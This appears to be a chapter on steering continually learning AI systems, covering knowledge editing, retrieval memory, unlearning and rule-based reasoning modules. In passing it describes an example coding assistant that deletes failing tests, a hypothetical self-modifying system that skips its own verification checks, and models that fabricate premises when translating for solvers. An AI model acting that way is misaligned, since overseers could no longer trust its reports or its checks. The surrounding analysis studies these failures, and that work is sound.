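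Designers could keep a way to lift the protection, so that core values resist change from experience but not from an authorised correction. A frozen module would make this fairly simple, because an engineer could replace it. If the protection is spread through the weights, engineers can switch off the penalty, but they still have to change the value without disturbing everything that depends on it, and in Quine's picture a great deal depends on the centre. They also have to notice the mistake, and a wrong value at the centre may look like consistent good behaviour for a long time, whereas a wrong belief at the edge soon produces errors that users complain about. It would therefore be sensible to protect only a few values this firmly, including the disposition to accept correction.

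## Correcting, adding and removing particular knowledge

Suppose a company that uses CodeBot replaces its chief executive, A, with B. CodeBot fills in approval forms and drafts announcements that quote the chief executive, so it needs the new name. Methods that preserve old knowledge don't help here, because the old name is now wrong. An engineer has to change one fact, along with whatever depends on it, and leave everything else unchanged.

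A successful correction passes five tests:

| Test | Example question | Right answer after the change | Usual name in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Who is the company's chief executive? | B | Efficacy or reliability |
| Paraphrase | Who runs the company? | B | Generalisation |
| Implied facts | Where did the company's chief executive go to university? | B's university | Portability or ripple effects |
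| Unrelated facts | Who founded the company? Who runs its main rival? | The same as before | Locality or specificity |
| Later learning | All of these, after further updates | The same again | Retention |

### Changing a record in memory

The simplest correction is to replace A's name with B's in the memory file. The weights still encode A as chief executive, because the training data included years of articles about A in the job. When someone asks CodeBot who the chief executive is, the software copies the corrected record into the model's context, where it conflicts with what the weights encode.

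Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, measured how such conflicts turn out. They collected 1,000 questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, still got wrong after reading its own explanation. They then gave it multiple-choice questions that offered both its old answer and the correct one.

| What the model read first | How often it chose the correct answer |
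|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.7% |
| A passage supporting the correct answer | 88.5% |
| A passage supporting its old answer | 14.0% |
| An irrelevant passage | 17.6% |

A correct record usually overrides the model's mistake, but here it failed to about one time in nine. The researchers had picked questions on which the model kept giving the wrong answer, and the model is small by current standards, so a newer system would probably do better on ordinary facts.

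The other rows show how a memory store can cause errors. If the store still holds last year's press release about A, a search may return it, and the model will then nearly always answer A. The model also did worse with an irrelevant passage than with no passage, so a search that returns one can be worse for CodeBot than not searching.

Retrieval fails more often on texts about real changes than on invented ones. *AKEW* (2024) reports that the performance of one method that supplies new facts through the context fell by 9% on unstructured text when the updates were invented, and by 52% when they came from real changes. The real texts were longer and more complicated, which made it harder to retrieve the right one.

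Implied facts are a particular problem for retrieval. Suppose someone asks CodeBot who has to sign a contract worth two million euros, and company policy requires the chief executive to sign. A search finds the policy but may miss the record that names B as chief executive, because the question doesn't mention that role. The model then answers A, the name stored in its weights. LightEdit, the system in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), uses a selector to pick out the edited facts that a question needs, though a selector can also miss relevant facts.

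A record does well on the other two tests. It has little effect on questions that don't retrieve it, and it stays the same until someone changes it.

### Editing the fact in the weights

An engineer can also try to change the fact inside the network. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" so that the model became less likely to answer "Seattle". Then they restored one internal state at a time to its undamaged value.

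Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from *feed-forward modules*, the parts of a layer that process each token separately.

ROME treats one such module as a store of keys and values. The module's first half turns the subject's name into a vector $k$, the key. A matrix $W$ in its second half turns the key into another vector, $v = Wk$, which carries facts about the subject. To replace A with B, the program works in three steps:

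1. It finds the company's key, $k_*$. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end with the company's name, and averages the vectors that reach $W$ at the name's last token.
2. It finds the wanted value, $v_*$. It searches for a vector that, if the module produced it at that token, would make the model complete "The company's chief executive is" with B. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The company is a", so that the model goes on treating the company as a company.
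3. It changes $W$ to $\hat W$ so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The matrix $C = KK^T$ comes from the keys $K$ of a large sample of Wikipedia text and records which directions other facts use heavily. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*)$, which equals the intended value $v_*$.

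The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key $k$, the value moves by a share $s$ of the same change:

$$\hat W k - Wk = s\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

Suppose keys have only two numbers and $k_* = (1, 1)$. Let $C$ be diagonal with entries 9 and 1, meaning that stored facts use the first direction much more than the second. A key at $(1, 0)$ then has $s = 0.1$, and a key at $(0, 1)$ has $s = 0.9$. If ROME ignored $C$, both would have $s = 0.5$. ROME therefore concentrates its side effects in directions that few facts use. But the edited model may also name B as chief executive of a rival company whose key resembles $k_*$.

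Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. After each edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases for the direct prompt and 96.4% for paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100% on the direct prompt, but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

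ROME edits work in one direction. After the engineer edits the model to name B as the company's chief executive, it may still be unable to name the company B runs, and that takes a second edit. The key also depends on the company's name, not the question, so a later edit to the company's headquarters uses nearly the same key as the edit to its chief executive. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes RoSE, a method for making several edits to one subject. It is not unusual for a company to have 40 changed facts, but in a test of successive edits on a Llama model with eight billion weights, RoSE's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

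### Facts that follow from the change

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether one edit changes the other facts it should. For the change from A to B, their checks would include these:

- Which company does B run? (a logical consequence)
- Where was the company's chief executive born? (a further fact about B)
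- Who runs the company that makes a certain product? (a route to the company through something else)
- Who is chief executive, if the question uses the company's other name?

They also check that the edit doesn't change facts it shouldn't, such as who founded the company. If the edit adds an item to a list, such as a new board member, the existing items must remain.

The researchers counted only edits that had succeeded on the direct question, and only test questions whose original facts the model had known. Even so, ROME and two other ways of editing weights, MEMIT and MEND, averaged between 38% and 66% across models. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact did better, beating ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and by 29 points on a LLaMA model with seven billion.

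Editing did worst on the logical consequences of facts about well-known subjects. On GPT-J, which has six billion weights, ROME scored 53.8% on logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because far more facts are tied to the chief executive of a famous company than to that of an obscure one. Putting the fact in the prompt did not solve the problem either. When GPT-3 was given recent facts this way, it got only 33.3% of their logical consequences right, partly because it often declined to answer.

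This comparison slightly favors memory, because the prompt always contained the right fact, as if every search had succeeded. The models are also old, and newer ones reason much better from their context. But there is little reason to expect better reasoning to repair an edit to the weights if the model still recalls A halfway through an argument. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models do worse on questions that need more intermediate steps. *ChainEdit* (2025) tries to fix this by using logical rules to work out which other facts need editing too, but that requires a rule for every consequence that matters.

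### Harder tests of weight edits

Many published success rates for weight editing are close to 100%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) found that much of this success came from how researchers scored the answers. Most tests used *teacher forcing*, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and has it predict only the next token. If an edit is meant to replace A's name with B's, and B's name has two words, the test supplies the first word and checks whether the model produces the second, even if the model would have started with A's name. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so a model that said "B" and then contradicted itself would pass.

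Yang and colleagues let edited models answer freely, with no preset length, and had another model judge the answers. They made one edit at a time to Llama-2-7b-chat, using questions it had got wrong. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with roughly 96% in the older kind of test. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time and MEMIT 55.2%. Success fell nearly as much on the older benchmarks, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

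Gu and colleagues found a further problem they call *surface compliance*, where an edited model gives the new answer when it writes freely but picks the old one from a list. With a method called RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer 72.5% of the time but chose it from a list only 41.9% of the time. AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to directions that barely affect existing facts, did better on both measures, with 78.0% and 79.4%.

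Including A's name in a list of options is a fair test, because the documents CodeBot reads at work will also include it. When the AlphaEdit model read a passage supporting the old answer before answering, it chose the new one only 5.9% of the time, less often than the unedited model did. The engineer therefore still has to find last year's press release, even after editing the weights.

### Many edits in a row

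A real company will also change its address, its products and eventually its chief executive again, so a model will need repeated edits to stay current. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made many edits, one after another, to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the models slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost all the earlier edits and fail at the language tasks, and new edits no longer worked. These "disabling edits" moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit.

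Newer methods withstand more edits, though how many more depends on the test. In Yang and colleagues' free-answer test, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link the collapse to damage to a few dominant directions in the weight matrices, which the model's general abilities depend on. In tests of up to 20,000 edits, they tried a method that protects those directions.

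Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, offer probably the clearest account of why order matters. MEMIT treats editing as a compromise. Write $W_0$ for the original matrix, $K$ and $V$ for the new keys and values, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ for the old ones. MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \lambda_2\,\|(W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

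The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the disturbance to old ones. Solving this once for 10,000 facts works well. If the facts arrive one at a time and the program solves a separate problem for each, ignoring earlier edits, the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that also protect earlier edits slow this to logarithmic growth. Liu and colleagues found an update rule that keeps the growth below a fixed limit. After each edit, it gives the same matrix as solving for all the facts together would. The proof assumes that keys and errors stay bounded, which stops being true as a model approaches collapse.

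On a Llama model with eight billion weights, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 successive edits. With the new rule, Qwen3-8B still gave the edited answer to 91.3% of CounterFact prompts after 10,000 edits. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. The edits worked on only 54.4% of paraphrased prompts after the first 1,000 and 49.0% after all 10,000, so the rule prevents collapse without making edits carry over much better to other wordings. The researchers counted an edit as successful if the new answer was the most probable one. This is easier than the free-answer test, so the 91.3% and the 10% are not comparable.

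The rule could also be used to remove an edit. It adds each edit to two running totals, so an engineer who had kept the key and value for "B is chief executive" could in principle subtract that edit's contribution from the totals and get the matrix that would have resulted without it. This is exact only if the edits change a single layer, or if the program treats each layer independently.

Editing a fact back to its earlier version does not undo the first edit. Gu and colleagues taught a model 1,000 correct facts, replaced them with false ones, and then taught it the correct facts again. With the editing method AlphaEdit, the model chose the answer it had just learned 79.4% of the time in the first round, 56.6% in the second and 56.8% in the third. If the board dismissed B and then reappointed B, the second correction to the model would work less well than the first.

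Edits also have to survive ordinary training, which a system like CodeBot goes through constantly. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that fine-tuning erases edited facts much more readily than facts from the original training. According to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), AlphaEdit's edits disappear more easily than MEMIT's, possibly because AlphaEdit stores them in little-used directions that later training can freely overwrite. Wen and Zhang protected edits considerably by freezing the layers that hold them, but CodeBot could not then use those layers to learn anything else.

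The largest test of knowledge editing on real changes favours simpler methods. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) collected 506,035 questions from five months of changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The language models tested failed about 82% of them. The researchers conclude that a searchable store of facts, or continued fine-tuning combined with merging model versions, can do better than specialised editing methods.

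### Keeping knowledge in a removable part

If the company's facts were all in one part of CodeBot, an engineer could replace that part without searching the rest of the network. According to *FlexOlmo* (2025), this separation would suit a hospital or publisher that wants to improve a model with its data without handing the data over, restrict which users can draw on the data, and withdraw it when a licence expires. The aim is to let the operator choose which data sources the model uses for each request, and remove a source after training.

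*Gradient routing*, from *Gradient Routing* (2024), controls where a network learns something. In a simplified form, each training example $z$ comes with a mask $\alpha_i(z)$, usually 0 or 1, for each weight:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\alpha_i(z)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

For documents about the company's leadership, the mask could be 1 in one small region of the network and 0 everywhere else. The whole network still processes the documents, but only that region learns from them, so an engineer could later delete the region or retrain it on documents about B.

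This depends on labelling the data before training. If an unlabelled news story mentions A, the rest of the network can learn the name from it, and deleting the region won't remove that. Other parts of the network may also come to rely on the region for something else. Both problems are worse in a deployed learner, because new data arrives from users unlabelled.

The rest of the network also has to work with a new part in place. Chen's talk slides, *On the Role of Structure in Building Controllable AI* (2026), describe a way to prepare for this during training. The method repeatedly disturbs the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token, so that the rest of the network learns to recover when given new ones. After being adapted to other languages, models trained this way averaged 62.7% accuracy on a test of drawing inferences between sentences, compared with 53.3% for models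 with standard training. On a question-answering test, they reached 92% of their final score within 5,000 updates, compared with 53% for the standard models. This is good evidence that a swappable part can work, but adapting a model to a whole language is a much larger change than correcting one fact, such as who a company's chief executive is.

Add-on modules have done badly at editing single facts. Among the methods Yang and colleagues tested, GRACE and WISE leave the original weights alone and store edits in extra memory modules, which an engineer could detach cleanly. Both did almost perfectly on Llama-2-7b-chat under the older scoring. When the model answered freely, GRACE succeeded 1.2% of the time and WISE 21.6%, mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information.

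### Removing knowledge

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some particular knowledge. Replacing A with B is different, because CodeBot should still know that A used to run the company. Suppose CodeBot has learned A's home address from an old contract, and A wants it removed. CodeBot now passes the five tests if it doesn't give the address in reply to a direct question, doesn't give it in reply to a paraphrase, doesn't reveal facts that imply it, keeps its other knowledge, and doesn't regain the address as it goes on learning.

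A model may fail to give an address because its weights no longer encode it, or because it has learned not to say an address that its weights still encode. These two cases look alike from the outside. A test can show that the knowledge is still there, but even many questions that the model fails to answer can't prove that it is gone.

Some methods change only what a model expresses. *Knowledge Control for Responsible Generative AI* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists unlearning, knowledge editing and interventions during inference as the core methods for controlling a trained model's knowledge. A filter that blocks A's address while CodeBot writes an answer is an intervention during inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

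Training can also hide knowledge without removing it. Chen estimates what a network encodes by extracting the word pairs that its simplest internal paths favour. Compared with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a version with extra safety training scored only about 0.05% lower on the measure for toxic pairs, but up to 8.43% higher on the measure for refusals in the later layers. The extra training seems to have taught the model to refuse while leaving most of the toxic material in place. These results concern toxic language, not facts, and Chen leaves open whether such simple paths capture enough of what a model remembers.

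In editing experiments by Gu and colleagues, a second set of edits replaced the first, and many of the model's answers went back to what they had been before any editing. Neither set had taught the model those original answers, so the first set had probably hidden them without erasing them.

Hiding the address may be good enough for many purposes in a frozen model, but it is riskier in a system that keeps learning. If CodeBot has only learned to withhold the address, later updates can weaken that habit even if none of them mentions A, much as fine-tuning on unrelated data erases edits. Even if the address is gone from the weights, CodeBot can learn it again from another copy of the contract. Deleting a record from external memory is more certain, but it doesn't change what the weights encode.

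### Which knowledge each way can steer

A record in memory suits facts with an exact value, such as a customer's currency, especially if they change often, like a company's number of employees. Further training is especially poor at updating such facts. In *Carpe Diem* (2023), models trained further on updated text scored close to zero on numbers and dates that had changed.

Editing the weights makes most sense for a few stable facts that the model has to recall without a search, such as the correct name of a product that CodeBot keeps misnaming. Each fact should consist of a subject, a relation and an object, and few other facts should depend on it. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, so ROME's results provide little evidence about whether an engineer could edit those.

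Removable parts suit knowledge with a clear source, such as a licensed archive or one customer's documents. The operator can remove everything from that source, but correcting a single entry requires one of the other methods.

These methods give little control over general knowledge, such as what chief executives do or when a contract needs a signature. A model learns this from a huge number of examples, so an engineer has no single record, key or source to change. A model with correct facts can also still draw wrong conclusions, as with CodeBot's habit of deleting failing tests.

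## Using separate reasoning modules to steer inference

One remedy for a habit like this is to send such decisions through a separate reasoning module with written rules, such as "delete a test only if a person has approved it". An engineer can then change what the system concludes by editing a rule, without retraining the network.

### A loan assistant with written rules

Suppose a bank uses a loan assistant with two parts. A neural network reads payslips, bank statements and employers' letters, and extracts a few facts about each applicant. A rule engine, which is ordinary software, applies the bank's policy to those facts. Write $x$ for the documents, $g_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, $c$ for the extracted facts and $R$ for the rules. The decision $y$ is then

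$$c = g_\theta(x), \qquad y = R(c)$$

The bank approves a loan if monthly debt payments are at most 40% of the applicant's monthly income and the applicant has been in the same job for at least 12 months. After some bad debts, the bank lowers the 40% limit to 36%.

| Applicant | Monthly income | Debt payments | Ratio | Months in job | Decision at 40% | Decision at 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
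| Ana | 4,000 | 1,400 | 35% | 36 | Approve | Approve |
| Ben | 3,000 | 1,140 | 38% | 24 | Approve | Refuse |
| Carla | 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% | 8 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dev | 2,500 | 1,200 | 48% | 60 | Refuse | Refuse |

Only Ben's decision changes. The bank can work out in advance that the new limit will also affect anyone else who meets the job condition and has a ratio above 36% but no higher than 40%. If it had instead retrained a network on examples of the stricter policy, it would have to test the network to find out which other decisions had changed.

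Now suppose Dev's latest payslip includes a one-off bonus of 1,000, and the network extracts 3,500 as his monthly income. His ratio comes out at 34%, so the engine approves his loan under either limit. The engine has applied a correct rule to a wrong number. The bank has to fix the extraction rather than change the limit again, because any limit low enough to refuse Dev would also refuse Ana, whose figures are correct.

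If the bank also trains the network on corrections from its staff, the loan assistant is a deployed learner. The rules stay as the bank wrote them, but the decision $R(g_\theta(x))$ can change whenever $\theta$ does.

### Translating a problem for a solver

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, had a language model write the rules as well as the facts. Their system works like this:

1. The model translates a problem from English into a formal language, as a set of facts, rules and a question.
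2. A *symbolic solver*, a program that follows fixed rules of logic, works out the answer.
3. A further program or a language model puts the answer back into words.

If the solver returns an error message, the model revises its translation and tries again. On five sets of logic problems, the system did 39.2% better on average than the same model answering directly, and 18.4% better than when it reasoned step by step. The models were of GPT-4's generation or older, so these gains are probably out of date. Solvers remain attractive mainly because their conclusions always follow from the formal statements they receive.

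That guarantee does not cover the translation. Suppose the bank's policy is to approve a loan only if the applicant has a steady income, or $\text{Approve} \rightarrow \text{Steady}$. If the model reverses the arrow, the solver will approve everyone with a steady income, whatever their debts. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that do not run from those that run but mean the wrong thing. A translation with a reversed arrow still runs, so no error message prompts a second attempt.

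Such errors are more common in realistic text. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) reports that translation accuracy drops sharply on problems with varied language and partly implicit logic, and that translation errors cause much of the faulty reasoning on them. A bank's policies and letters are probably closer to those problems than to tidy logic puzzles.

Later systems mostly try to improve the translation. LINC makes several translations and takes the majority answer, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains. This helps with occasional errors but not with errors the model makes every time. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes two other systems. CLOVER breaks complicated sentences into simpler ones before translating them, and VERUS-LM uses feedback from the reasoning engine to correct errors of meaning as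 well as form.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, check translations without relying on a language model's judgement. Their program uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence, turns each into logic, and has a solver test whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. Allowing several readings is important because many sentences are ambiguous. "A manager must approve every large loan" could mean that each large loan needs some manager's approval, or that one particular manager has to approve them all:

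$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Large}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{Manager}(y) \land \text{Approves}(y,x))\big)$$

$$\exists y\,\big(\text{Manager}(y) \land \forall x\,(\text{Large}(x) \rightarrow \text{Approves}(y,x))\big)$$

The program accepts either formula. It rejects a well-formed translation only after a complete search finds no matching reading, and it abstains if the search is incomplete or the grammar cannot handle the sentence. When Clark and Katz used it to filter translations before they reached a solver, every answer the system gave was correct. This result excludes problems on which the program abstained, and most of the benchmarks use simpler sentences than a loan policy would. The program can also help a model repair its mistakes. The repair rate rose from 4.8% to 22.8% when the model received feedback, and to 62.6% when it was also given the closest acceptable reading.

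A simpler precaution is for a bank to have people write the rules and let the model translate only the applicant's facts. A bad translation then affects one applicant instead of the whole policy.

Designers also need to make sure that the solver does the reasoning. In tests on legal texts, *Know Your Limits* (2026) had language models reason over the formal statements themselves, and their answers still differed from the solver's. Several models were most accurate with this approach, perhaps because a model can disregard a flaw in the translation that a solver would follow exactly. But if a model can depart from the formal statements, a designer who changes one of them cannot be sure that the conclusions will change to match.

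### Correcting intermediate concepts

In a *concept bottleneck*, a design from work by Koh and colleagues, a network first predicts concepts that people can name and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In the loan assistant, one concept might be "steady job". If the network marks this as true for someone on a two-month contract, a loan officer can change it to false, and the system recalculates the decision. This corrects only that application, and the bank has to retrain the network to stop it from repeating the mistake.

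The part that goes from concepts to answers is usually a small learned network rather than a set of written rules, and this is a disadvantage if learning continues. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) compared a concept bottleneck with DeepProbLog, which combines neural networks with rules written by people. The task was to add two handwritten digits. When trained on all the data at once, both systems got about 96% of the sums right.

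The researchers then split the training into nine tasks with increasingly large sums. With the same replay method, the concept bottleneck finished with 18.6% accuracy across all the tasks and DeepProbLog with 68.3%, even though the researchers had labelled the individual digits in a tenth of the concept bottleneck's examples and none of DeepProbLog's. The concept bottleneck could forget how to add as well as what a digit looked like, while DeepProbLog could forget only the latter.

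Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language model, Steerling-8B, whose outputs all pass through concepts that people can inspect. An operator can suppress a concept, or apply the pattern of concepts behind "I cannot help with that" to a harmful request. The company reports that these methods reduced the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 80% to 29% without further training, and that they worked better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples.

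These are the developer's own figures. The fine-tuned model in the comparison was a LLaMA model, so the difference may not come entirely from the method. The post does not report how often the intervention makes Steerling-8B refuse harmless requests. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to stress-test the approach and that the approach depends on the quality of the concepts.

### Choosing settings for a fixed program

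A language model can also choose the settings of a conventional program and let that program act. For example, if a bank manager asks for more caution with people in new jobs, the model could raise the required time in a job from 12 months to 18. Staff can read the new setting before it takes effect.

Li, Lomonaco and Vaccarella (2026), in *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*, tested this design on a simulated system that divides computing work between the cloud and smaller machines closer to the data:

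1. A manager writes a request, for instance that at most 64 megabytes may cross into the cloud.
2. A model with two billion weights turns the request into standard clauses that people can read, and chooses settings from three to five allowed values each.
3. A validator checks that the output has the right form and uses only allowed values. If not, it rejects the output and the previous settings stay in force.
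4. A fixed controller assigns the work every second under those settings, until the next request or a declared change in conditions.

The clauses automatically determine the deadlines and weights that define the goal, so the model cannot choose the goal it is scored against. However, the validator accepts poor settings if they are within the allowed values, and it cannot enforce a constraint that the designers left out.

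The model in this design keeps learning, so it can also forget. The researchers measured forgetting by how well the controller performed, not by whether the model's text had changed. Let $J$ be the score of a simulated run with the model's settings, $J_{\text{best}}$ the score with the best settings a search could find, and $J_{\text{default}}$ the score with the default settings. In simplified form, their measure is

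$$\text{gap} = \frac{J_{\text{best}} - J}{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{default}}}$$

A gap of 0 means the settings are as good as those the search found, and a gap of 1 means they are no better than the defaults. Without replay, the average gap on earlier tasks grew by 0.23 to 0.26 as new kinds of request arrived. The gap grew by 0.67 to 0.70 when the requests stayed the same but prices and capacities changed, because nothing in the wording showed that the right settings were different. Replaying 50 examples from each earlier stage limited the growth to 0.07.

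Typical mistakes were dropping a clause or inventing a setting name. A validator would catch the invented name, but a list with a missing clause can still look valid, and the controller would then not act on something the manager had asked for.

The model helped most with unfamiliar wording. On wordings from the training data, a simple grammar parser had a gap of 0.31, about the same as the model's 0.29 to 0.33. On new wordings, the parser's gap was 0.84 and the model's was 0.37 to 0.38. All these results come from one small model, and the same simulator provided both its training labels and its test, so they are weak evidence of performance on real machines.

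### Letting a system replace its own procedures

*Human-Inspired Continuous Learning of Internal Reasoning Processes* (Su, 2026) proposes a system that learns reasoning procedures as well as facts. The system starts with hand-written code for activities such as planning, reflection and verification, and records every step it takes. A learned procedure can replace a piece of the original code if it does better in tests. The system keeps basic recovery functions so it can return to a stable state after a failure.

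The experiment used a single simulated task, in which the system had to identify at which of eight moments a temperature sensor had failed. Su ran three versions 20 times each. The version with no learning took 32.42 seconds on average and called the language model about four times. Reusing records from earlier runs cut this to 26.16 seconds and three calls. A version that could also write its own decision code took 28.37 seconds but needed only one call. Su describes the fall from 32.42 to 26.16 seconds as a 23.9% reduction, but it is 19.3% of the original time. Su reports no accuracy figures, so the experiment shows that learning made the system faster but not whether its conclusions were right.

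This design could easily weaken a designer's control, because the system can learn to change how it verifies its work, and a language model helps decide whether a new procedure is reliable enough to use. Suppose a loan assistant learns that applicants from one large employer nearly always pass the debt check, and starts skipping it for them to save time. Its decisions on past applications would look fine, but if the bank lowered its debt limit, the assistant wouldn't apply the new limit to those applicants. If the new procedure is code, an engineer could find the problem by reading it, which is an advantage over a habit in the weights. But this only helps if someone reads each replacement.

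### Reasoning shortcuts

A *reasoning shortcut* occurs when a system satisfies its rules and gets its training answers right, but its concepts do not mean what the designer thinks they do. Suppose the loan assistant's network produces two yes-or-no concepts, "enough income" and "steady job", and the engine approves a loan if both are true. The bank trains the network only on whether loan officers approved each application. The network could swap the two concepts and every decision would still be right, because the rule gives the same result in either order.

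Then the bank drops the job condition. The engine stops checking the concept called "steady job", which actually tracks income, and starts approving people who can't afford their loans. Nobody could have noticed the swap from the system's decisions before the bank changed the rule.

Marconato and colleagues proved that training on final answers cannot rule out such shortcuts in systems like DeepProbLog. Any assignment of concepts that satisfies the rules on every training example fits the data equally well. One of their tests starts with only four sums of handwritten digits: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. Suppose the network reads every picture of a 4 as the number $t$. To get the sums right, it must read the other pictures as follows:

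$$6 \mapsto 10-t, \qquad 0 \mapsto t-4, \qquad 8 \mapsto 12-t, \qquad 2 \mapsto t-2$$

The correct reading is $t = 4$, but all six whole numbers from 4 to 9 fit the data. With $t = 5$, for example, the network reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7, and still gets all four sums right.

A series of tasks creates more opportunities for shortcuts. In an example from the same study, a system must determine whether two objects are the same colour. The first task has only red and grey objects, and the system learns both colours correctly. The second has only green and blue objects, so the system can classify green as "red" and blue as "grey" and still get every answer right. Replaying pairs from the first task does not expose the mistake, because those pairs contain only red and grey. The mistake appears when a red object is paired with a green one and the system answers that they match.

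The researchers' remedy, called COOL, is a form of *concept rehearsal*. People label the concepts in a small number of examples. When the system moves to a new task, it replays stored examples together with the concepts that the previous version predicted for them. For each replayed example, training minimises

$$\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{new}}(c \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)\big) - \beta \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$$

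The first term penalises any change in the concepts $c$ that the system uses to reach its final answer $y$. The second term keeps $y$ correct, as ordinary replay does. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each term.

The researchers tested COOL on the digit sums and on a five-task series about the colours and shapes of objects. Without concept labels, accuracy on new combinations of familiar digits or objects was about 10% for the digits and 25% for the objects. Adding labels to ordinary replay did not help much, because the system learned good concepts in one task and lost them in the next. Compared with ordinary replay, COOL's concept accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher on the digits and 60 points higher on the objects, and its accuracy on new combinations was 40 and 60 points higher. It needed labels for only 1% of the training data, or about 30 examples per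 task for the digits and 12 for the objects.

These were small image tasks in which the rules were correct and the meanings of the concepts never changed. If a meaning did change, for example because a bank decided to count long-term freelance work as a steady job, COOL's penalty would hold the network to the old definition until someone relabelled the stored examples.

More recently, *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) identified further kinds of translation error in language models that translate for solvers, namely fabricated, omitted and contradictory statements. A fabricated premise can have much the same effect as a shortcut. If the model adds "the applicant has a guarantor", the solver can produce a valid proof that the loan meets the policy. Checking each formula against its sentence, as Clark and Katz do, would not reveal an omission, because an omitted statement has no formula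 to check.

### Models that reason in text

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If the answer depended on that text, designers could steer inference without a separate module, by telling the model how to reason.

Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance versus Sensibility*, tested whether models follow such instructions. Each problem suited one of three forms of reasoning: *deduction* applies a general rule to a case, *induction* infers a rule from examples, and *abduction* looks for the most likely explanation. They told GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and several open-weight models which form to use, whether or not it suited the problem. Another language model classified the models' reasoning, and its classifications agreed well with human judges'.

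The models ignored the instruction and used the form that suited the problem in 43.5% of cases, and followed an unsuitable instruction in only 18.6%. Both percentages are out of all cases, including those where the instruction suited the problem. If each form came up equally often, the models followed about 28% of unsuitable instructions. Qwen models complied less with their built-in thinking mode on than off.

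Ignoring the instruction often helped the user. On deduction problems, answers were 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate when the model used reasoning that suited the problem than when it followed an unsuitable instruction. But a bank might have good reason to insist on deduction, so that the assistant applies the policy rather than guessing why an applicant missed a payment. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found a similar trade-off in mathematics, where longer reasoning and training aimed at reasoning often made models worse at following users' constraints.

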